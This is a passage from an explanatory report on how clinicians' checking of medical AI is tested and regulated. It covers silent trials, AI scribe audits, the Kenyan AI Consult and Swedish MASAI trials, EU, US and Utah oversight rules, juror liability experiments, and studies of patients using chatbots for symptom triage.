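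Counting the first 50 colonoscopies after each stop would be more practical. If results from the same endoscopist had a correlation of, say, 0.02, the design effect would be 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about 2, so each group would need roughly 1,630 colonoscopies from 33 endoscopists.

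## How is clinician oversight tested in real care?

At work, a clinician using AI has a queue of patients and no researcher watching. Hospitals can find out in steps whether clinicians still check the advice under these conditions, starting with an AI whose output nobody sees:

| Step | What happens | What it adds about the human check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent trial | The AI runs on current patients, but staff do not see its output | How often the AI and the clinicians disagree, and on which patients |
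| Simulated shift | Clinicians use the AI at a realistic pace on invented patients | Whether they catch planted errors when they are busy |
| Small live study | A few clinicians use the AI with real patients | Whether they read, edit or ignore the advice |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides who gets AI support | Whether patients do better |
| Monitoring | The hospital keeps records after adopting the AI | Whether checking lasts as staff, patients and software change |

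Few studies take place in real care. The review by Jackson and colleagues found only 2 among 45, and even very large studies may involve no live patients. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,250 treatment plans that 250 physicians wrote with and without AI. Plans written with the AI scored about 13 points higher out of 100 than those written without it. But the score measured how many clinical requirements a plan covered, so it can't show whether patients would live longer.

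### Silent trials

In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a researcher points out that an AI that works in one hospital may fail in another. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents the silent trial as a way for a hospital to get evidence from its own patients before relying on a tool.

Because clinicians decide without seeing the AI's advice, a silent trial also shows how many of their decisions the advice could change for better or worse. Suppose that on 1,000 scans, only the AI is right on 60 and only the clinician is right on 25. If clinicians search just as carefully once they can see the advice, it can correct up to 60 errors and introduce up to 25 new ones. The trial doesn't measure how many of these decisions clinicians would actually change.

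Hiding the output also protects the reference standard. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes a kidney swell, on ultrasound images. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons operated on it, although that decision also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. If surgeons had seen the model's prediction, it could have influenced whom they operated on and made the model appear more accurate than it was.

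Few teams use silent trials to prepare for clinician oversight. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) found that reports overwhelmingly gave technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer compared the AI's output with what on-site clinicians established about the patient, and relatively few discussed how people would interact with the tool.

### Simulated shifts and first patients

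Simulation lets researchers plant errors without endangering anyone, as in the intensive care study by Festor and colleagues. If the workload is realistic, it also shows whether clinicians have time to find those errors. AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to edit. *For the record* (2026), a review of these tools, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes a day editing, which an experiment with one or two notes would not reveal.

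In a small live study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months. They rated 356 of the notes (4.7%) for errors on their own time. Such ratings can identify common faults, but physicians can't report errors they overlook. The rated notes may also differ from the other 95%.

Surveys have the same limitation. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), clinicians reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted text on average, and those with more trust in the tools reported checking less. They may have sensibly skipped passages that rarely contain errors, or they may have become complacent, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

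An independent audit of the drafts can show how many errors clinicians need to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three AI scribes already in use and found errors in about a third of the notes. The figure fell to 24.8% when they excluded invented identities and dates, which a patient's record would normally have filled in. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and the team counted only those that survived. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone could produce a gap that large, so a hospital can't compare two products by error rates from different audits.

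### Replies to patients' messages

Checking AI-drafted replies to patients is a routine task that leaves detailed computer records. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 staff at a New York health system. The staff used 19.4% of the drafts overall, and better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so many drafts only gave staff more text to read or skip.

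These logs can't show how many errors staff missed, because a draft sent unchanged may be good or may contain a mistake nobody noticed. The most dangerous mistakes may be especially hard to notice, because a reply can omit something vital even when every sentence in it is true. TechTarget describes an evaluation in which 7.1% of AI-written replies posed a safety risk and 0.6% a risk of death, mostly because they did not tell the patient to seek care urgently.

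*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found that when clinicians used AI drafts, they made relatively more errors such as failing to escalate a problem or to say when the patient should seek further help. An AI checker flagged these errors. The drafts may not have caused the difference, because the messages that clinicians answered with a draft may have differed from the rest.

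AI checkers can also fail to notice when a text leaves something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five ways of improving AI checkers of clinical notes, and none made them detect omissions well enough to be useful on a single note.

A clinic could measure how many errors its clinicians miss by planting errors in a few AI drafts and having the software hold those messages before they reach patients. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers instead compared drafts with clinicians' own replies for 146,000 conversations. This method is faster, but a draft can closely resemble a clinician's reply and still lack the one sentence telling the patient to go to hospital.

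### Why trials randomize clinicians

A trial with a comparison group is needed to show whether patients are better off, since none of these steps does. AI advice about one patient can affect how a clinician treats the next, so many trials randomly assign each clinician to work either always with AI or always without it. Randomizing whole clinics also keeps clinicians who use AI from passing on what they learn to colleagues who don't, because everyone at a clinic is in the same group.

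Both approaches need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, applies here too, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician. Researchers in Kenya planned a trial with 9,000 patients, about 90 for each of 100 clinicians, and assumed a design effect of 1.5. At that value, the sample would provide about as much information as 6,000 independent patients.

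A design effect of 1.5 implies a *ρ* of only about 0.006. If the researchers had randomized their 16 clinics instead, with about 560 patients in each and the same *ρ*, the design effect would have been about 4.2. The same 9,000 patients would have given about as much statistical precision as 2,200 individually randomized patients.

### AI advice in Kenyan primary care

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the results of that trial, run in 2025 at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a doctor to consult, provided the care. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read each officer's notes during the visit. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one, along with advice that the officer could accept, change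 or ignore.

The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

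| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

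Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI, but the odds of failure were lower with AI after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, and another contributed 90 with AI and 585 without. If treatment was more likely to fail at the first clinic whoever saw the patient, the raw percentages would make the AI look worse than it was. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but I would put less weight on a result that changes direction after adjustment. In any case, the confidence interval includes no effect.

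The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% with the same design effect would take about 32,000 patients. The trial's estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The improvement in the notes is clearer but harder to interpret, because officers could copy the AI's text into the record. A better written plan does not necessarily mean that the patient received better care. The groups did not differ detectably in their prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs. The University of Birmingham used the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, although the main outcome showed no significant difference.

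An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), also judged care from patient records. It found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Some of its authors were from OpenAI. In the later trial, OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the design or analysis.

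The trial also gives unusually direct evidence of how clinicians respond to AI advice in practice. Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 521 of these involved ignoring some or all of the advice, since only 195 responses followed it fully.

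Under-reliance therefore seems to have been the main problem, as it was for the dermatologists in Küper's experiment, and it may have limited the AI's benefit to patients. However, the officers may have had good but unrecorded reasons for not following the advice, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Over-reliance is harder to assess, because only 42 of the 1,000 alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice. A review of red alerts also misses the cases in which the AI wrongly showed green, which are the ones where an officer could make an omission error.

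### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

The MASAI trial in Sweden could randomize individual women because software assigned their images to a group after the X-rays were taken. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that, in the AI group, the AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each image. Two radiologists read images that scored 10 out of 10, and only one read the rest, about 92% of the total. The trial therefore tested reduced human checking as well as a new tool.

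Radiologists saw the risk score from the start but were told to reveal the AI's marks only after reading the image themselves. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to influence the radiologists. The mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues suggested that readers miss more cancers when they expect few, so a high score should make them more alert. A low score should reduce false alarms, but it could also make a reader less likely to find a cancer that the AI had missed.

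Cancers that appear between screening rounds, called interval cancers, show whether this happened often enough to matter. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give the final results:

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
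| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a set limit, in this case a 20% increase in interval cancers. The top of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just below that limit. The trial therefore supports replacing the second reader for most women, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

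The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have appeared before the next screening round. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers (338 compared with 262 without AI), but the interval cancer rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Finding the extra cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show how many were simply found sooner.

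Radiologists often overrode the AI. It flagged 655 women as extra-high risk, and Hernström and colleagues had told the radiologists to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the other 400 or so would have increased total recalls by more than a third. To judge whether the radiologists were right, researchers would need to know how many of those 400 turned out to have cancer.

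The same 16 radiologists read images in both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. This prevents one group from getting the better readers, but habits could carry over between sessions, as in trials that randomize case by case. The clinics' detection rates from before the trial would provide a rough check for this carryover.

### What researchers should report about the people using AI

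Three checklists cover these stages. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small live studies and covers users in the most detail. It recommends reporting how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, whether it changed their minds, how usable the system was and how performance changed with practice.

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI (both 2020) are checklists for reporting the protocols and results, respectively, of randomized trials. Both include items on the expertise users need, how people handle the AI's input data, and how its output contributes to decisions. Both also call for an analysis of the AI's errors or an explanation of why no analysis was done. New versions of the general SPIRIT and CONSORT checklists, which the AI versions extend, came out in 2025. The Kenyan team still used CONSORT-AI, together with the cluster-trial extension of the 2010 CONSORT checklist.

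None of the three specifically covers how often users accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. A trial can therefore follow CONSORT-AI and still leave readers unable to tell over-reliance from under-reliance. In the Kenyan trial, experts went beyond the checklist and judged both the advice and the officer's response to it.

### Monitoring overrides after adoption

A trial tests one version of a tool for a limited time. After that, suppliers update the software, new staff arrive and clinicians' habits change. Hospitals can track how often clinicians override the AI, and Penda tracked how many visits ended with an alert still red.

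Like an agreement rate, an override rate does not show whether clinicians rejected the right pieces of advice. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 100, for an override rate of 10%. The first clinic rejects 40 of the wrong pieces and accepts 10, while the second rejects only 5 and accepts 45.

How much clinicians edit AI drafts is ambiguous in the same way. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 41% of those using AI scribes said they corrected nearly all of their notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. The GPs who corrected few notes may have had better drafts or read them less carefully.

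To distinguish the two clinics, a hospital would have to review some of the advice that clinicians accepted. In a random sample of 100 accepted cases from each clinic, reviewers would expect to find about one error at the first and five at the second. A difference this small could arise by chance, so a sample of several hundred would be safer. Hospitals could also switch the tool off at random times, as in a stepped double wedge design, to check whether clinicians have lost skill.

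## What do laws and courts require of the clinician who checks the AI?

The main rules on clinical AI require that somebody be able to check the AI, or that a professional make the final decision. None of them sets a share of errors that a clinician must catch. After a patient has been harmed, courts consider whether a particular clinician acted reasonably.

### European rules on oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In medicine, these are mainly systems that count as medical devices and need certification by an outside body, plus systems that triage emergency patients. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also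 be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Most of these requirements apply to the system's maker. Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether clinicians catch errors, and awareness of automation errors is weak protection on its own. In Skitka's study, students who learned about these errors beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions than other students but missed just as many events that the automation did not announce.

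As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of August 2, 2027, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postpone it to August 2, 2028.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gives patients a right to information about the use of AI in their care and leaves decisions to medical professionals. In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) interpret it, together with a 2017 Italian law, as calling for a meaningful explanation instead of a generic notice. A doctor who accepts every AI recommendation without reading it would still formally meet Law 132's requirement that professionals make the decisions.

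### What US regulators mean by a review

US federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the FDA revised in January 2026, explains the conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information and make recommendations to health professionals, so software that advises patients does not qualify. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

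That last condition covers what the software allows the clinician to do, whether or not the clinician does it. A review must also be able to expose the error. Citations from CORA, the dermatology assistant, often failed to do this when they seemed to support a wrong answer.

Clinicians may soon have less information about the AI tools they check. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a commentary on health AI policy, reports that from December 28 a federal rule will stop requiring certified health-record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs.

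States are filling some of the gaps. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, counts 33 state laws on health AI signed by the end of July 2026. Utah has gone furthest in defining a real check, in draft legislation that its AI office published on November 24. According to Nonalgorithmic, "meaningful review" in the draft means that a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient, and can change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

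- reviewing some of the outputs and skipping the rest
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- verifying merely that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in
- letting an output take effect by default if the clinician does not intervene
- giving the reviewer so many outputs, or so little time or information, that nobody could judge each one properly

This would rule out the empty countersigning that Sánchez warns about. The last item is the hardest to apply, because an inspector has to know how much time is too little. Planting errors in the AI's outputs could help establish that. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors at 10 outputs an hour but 40% at 30 an hour, the hospital would have trouble arguing that review at the faster pace was meaningful.

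### An AI that writes acne prescriptions

Utah is also testing AI with less review than the draft describes. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions to adults without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the second-stage reviews are daily and that the stage covers 500 patients, rather than ending at the 500th.

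The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne, so most of its mistakes should be minor. Under Utah's draft, only the first stage would count as meaningful review. Systems that treat patients without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which Nolla already has. Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that it is not an endorsement and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. The contract cannot waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

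Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, but suppose that 4% of prescriptions are wrong. Suppose also that a reviewing physician notices half of the wrong ones, which is the share of wrong advice that Choudhury's nurses and physicians rejected. For the third stage, take an invented workload of 200 prescriptions a week, of which the physician samples 20. With one prescription per patient, the expected numbers are:

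| Stage | Prescriptions | Wrong | Wrong and reviewed | Wrong and noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients 1–100, before issue | 100 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Patients 101–500, after issue | 400 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Each later week, sample after issue | 200 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the third stage, 7.6 of the 8 errors each week would go unnoticed. A more careful reviewer would hardly help, because even a perfect one would find only 0.8 a week. From the second stage on, the reviewer can correct an error only after the patient has the prescription.

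A sample is meant to estimate the error rate, but a weekly sample of 20 does this slowly. The physician would notice no errors in about two weeks out of three (0.98²⁰ = 67%). If a software update doubled the error rate to 8%, the physician would still notice none in 44% of weeks. The state could set an alarm for eight or more noticed errors in ten weeks, which would give a false alarm about 5% of the time at the old rate. The alarm would detect the doubling only about 55% of the time. By then, the AI would have issued 2,000 prescriptions, about 160 of them wrong.

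Rare, serious errors are harder still to detect. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 61% chance that the first 500 patients included no dangerous prescriptions. The weekly sample would then contain one about every 50 weeks, which is nearly the length of the pilot.

A larger sample would measure the error rate better without catching most errors. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a plan for physicians to verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% at random. If the error rate were 4%, 10,000 renewals would include 400 errors, and a 10% sample would contain about 40 of them. Those would be enough to estimate the rate, but nobody would check the other 360. The pilot had not reached the sampling stage by November, when Tanner reported that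 a practitioner was still authorizing every request. In April, Utah's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot on the grounds that a renewal requires a clinical reassessment.

Reviewing more prescriptions would not reveal every error. The record may look fine if a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, and a sample of issued prescriptions leaves out patients whom the AI wrongly turned away. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also find it reasonable, so a low error count could mean good prescriptions or lax reviewing. To tell which, the state could have physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's, include some deliberately wrong prescriptions in the sample, and follow up with patients.

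### Who gets the blame

A malpractice case usually depends on whether the clinician met the standard of care, or did what a reasonable clinician would have done. In the United States, lay jurors may decide this, so researchers have tested how AI affects their judgement. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University.

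The main study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, used two invented cases in which a radiologist missed something on a CT scan. In one it was a brain bleed that led to irreversible brain damage, and in the other a lung cancer that killed the patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers recruited ordinary people and randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned about the AI's error rate. Nonalgorithmic gives three of the results for the 652 adults who read the brain bleed case:

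| Version | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, participants were as likely to side with the radiologist as when there was no AI, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

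If the five groups were about equal in size, each had about 130 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the 16.6-point rise is about 5 to 28 points. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. Participants also judged the case from a written summary, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating as a jury.

The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the study measures blame for rejecting correct advice. When a doctor correctly rejects an AI's false alarm, there is rarely an injured patient who could sue.

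Older research suggests that jurors are lenient towards doctors who defer to AI. HealthExec's *Liability for following AI treatment recommendations not so clear-cut* describes an experiment led by Kevin Tobia with 2,000 US adults, which found that following AI advice could reduce a doctor's liability risk in some circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* (2021) reports that participants favoured physicians who followed AI recommendations even when these turned out to be wrong. It advises physicians to follow the AI unless they feel strongly that it is wrong.

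### How fear of a lawsuit could raise over-reliance

Suppose a doctor considers missing a bleed 50 times as bad, legally, as ordering an unnecessary scan. Considering legal risk alone, a scan is worth ordering if the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 51, or 2.0%. If an AI flag makes the doctor 1.3 times as likely to lose a lawsuit (72.9 ÷ 56.3), a miss becomes 65 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, and the threshold falls to 1 in 66, or 1.5%. The change is small, but it affects every doubtful flag, and most flags are false when a condition is rare. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which extra scans raise costs and make patients anxious.

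Liability should mainly push radiologists to accept the AI's flags. A radiologist who dismisses a flag leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use, while one who accepts a false flag usually risks only an unnecessary test. Agreeing with an AI that flags nothing gives no similar protection, since jurors did not excuse a radiologist for missing a bleed that the AI had also missed. Liability could therefore increase commission errors (acting on a false flag) without increasing omission errors (missing a finding the AI did not flag).

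Contracts can also shift responsibility to the clinician. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Leaving the final decision to a doctor can therefore protect the company whether or not the doctor is able to catch the tool's error.

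Experiments with recorded or written cases leave this pressure out, because no patient can sue and nobody records when participants disagree with the AI. Küper's dermatologists kept 90% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. In a US clinic, each rejection of correct advice about a melanoma would be a legal risk, so they might have followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong.

Studies in real care also don't show how legal pressure affects clinicians' responses to AI. Clinicians in Sweden and Kenya often overrode the AI, but Sweden compensates injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence, so its radiologists may have less to fear than American ones. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of US radiologists that any AI flag they dismiss will go into a permanent file for their hospital's lawyers. Legal pressure would be making those radiologists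 more deferential if they accepted more flags than the other half did, whether right or wrong, and more careful if they accepted more of only the right ones.

### The case for keeping clinicians liable

A doctor who faces no consequences for passing on wrong advice has less reason to check it. Skitka's group found some support for this in a later flight-simulation experiment, in which students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. The experiment did not test legal liability, but the result suggests that accountability can make people check more carefully.

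Jurors also seem to judge radiologists less harshly for missing a finding if they read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a second study by Bernstein's team, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains that the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand, even though that radiologist had missed the bleed twice. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to form an independent opinion first, if there is time. The false-alarm figures also support doing so, because jurors who knew how often the AI was wrong no longer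 treated its flag as damning.

So liability may encourage clinicians to check the AI's advice if they can be blamed for not checking it, but to defer to it if they can be blamed for disagreeing.

Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants laws that protect physicians when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for harmful errors by tools they require physicians to use. These changes would end the unfairness of blaming a doctor for an error nobody could see, but broad protection could also remove a reason to check the AI.

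Utah's draft is narrower. It presumes that a clinician who acts on wrong AI output met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient can defeat the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption does not protect a clinician who rejects correct advice, so it could make clinicians more likely to follow the AI when they are in doubt.

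The draft leaves a jury to decide what a reasonable provider would have caught, and experiments with planted errors could inform that decision. If 18 of 20 radiologists working under normal conditions missed a planted error similar to the one the defendant missed, a jury would have good reason to doubt that the defendant should have caught it.

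## How do patients judge and act on AI advice?

Many patients now ask a chatbot about a symptom at home, where nobody else sees the answer. Rules on clinical oversight assume that AI advice reaches patients through a clinician.

A patient who reads that a headache is probably harmless has little to check this against, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan again. In Xu's skin experiment, for example, members of the public did better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong. Patients also choose what to tell the system, while clinicians in most experiments get advice on a case that researchers have prepared. What the patient does, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance, usually matters most, so a patient who can't name a dangerous infection but goes straight to hospital has made the right decision.

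*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's untidy account and the organized case on which researchers test a model. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

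### A trial of chatbots with the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a symptom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

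The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used an LLM, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice, and scored a point for conditions if at least one was on the doctors' list. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

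| | Models alone | People using the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of at most 48%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users. The scenarios described common conditions, which many people can recognize without help, so chatbots might compare better on rarer ones.

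The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% concerns naming a condition. The choice of where to seek help affects the patient more directly, and the models alone got that wrong in over 40% of cases, so these chatbots would have directed many people to the wrong place even if communication had been perfect.

### Where the information got lost

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter of the models' success was lost before participants had one to judge. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with a user message that left out necessary information. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told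 to seek emergency care.

The second loss was larger. The number of participants who named a relevant condition was at most half the number who had seen one in the conversation. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these suggestions, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers, so people did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Because participants gave no answer before the conversation, nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR, or tell how many people gave up a correct idea because of a chatbot.

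Tests without real users would have missed these problems. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Exam questions were also a poor guide, since models scored above 80% on some topics where their human users scored below 20%.

### Newer models that ask questions

Bean's team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well behind the best available. A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an ordinary chatbot asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies. People who brought their own health questions were more satisfied with a version designed to ask for context.

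Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale with Google's Gemini in *SymptomAI*. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to an ordinary chat or to one of four styles of interview led by the AI. The AI then listed possible diagnoses. Users reported what a clinician had diagnosed, and that diagnosis was among the AI's top five in 77.5% of cases when the AI asked standard medical-history questions and in 72.1% when it chose its own questions. All four interview styles were significantly more accurate than the ordinary chat.

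Only 1,228 users reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some may have had it before the chat, which would make their symptoms easier to describe. The study also scored the AI's list, not what users concluded from it. It therefore suggests a remedy for the first loss in Bean's trial but gives no evidence on the second.

Some tests of newer systems have no human participants. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave 60 written cases to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. But the 64 responses covered only two emergencies, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned the same asthma attack. The system made no such errors in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies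 such as stroke.

The advice on borderline cases also changed more often when the patient mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms (13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% without the remark). About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticizes the test for making the system choose one of four fixed answers, which real patients would not ask it to do. It reran the cases on six models in four formats, including messages written as a patient would write them.

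### When a dermatologist checks the app

An app company can reduce the burden on patients by having a clinician check the AI's output. *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026) asked 879 Dutch adults to imagine checking a mole with an app. Each person saw a high-risk and a low-risk result, once from AI alone and once from AI supervised by a dermatologist. Average trust was 65.7 out of 100 for AI alone and 76.9 with the dermatologist.

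Half of the participants imagined being worried about the mole and half merely curious. Combining the two groups gives these intentions:

| Result and intention | AI alone | AI with dermatologist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk: see a GP the same day | 58% | 66% |
| High risk: no appointment within a week | 10% | 6% |
| Low risk: see a GP within a week anyway | 34% | 28% |

The researchers had made up the results, so none was right or wrong, and participants could not tell whether the dermatologist had caught any errors. Their extra trust was a response to the supervision label, and it is warranted only if the supervision works.

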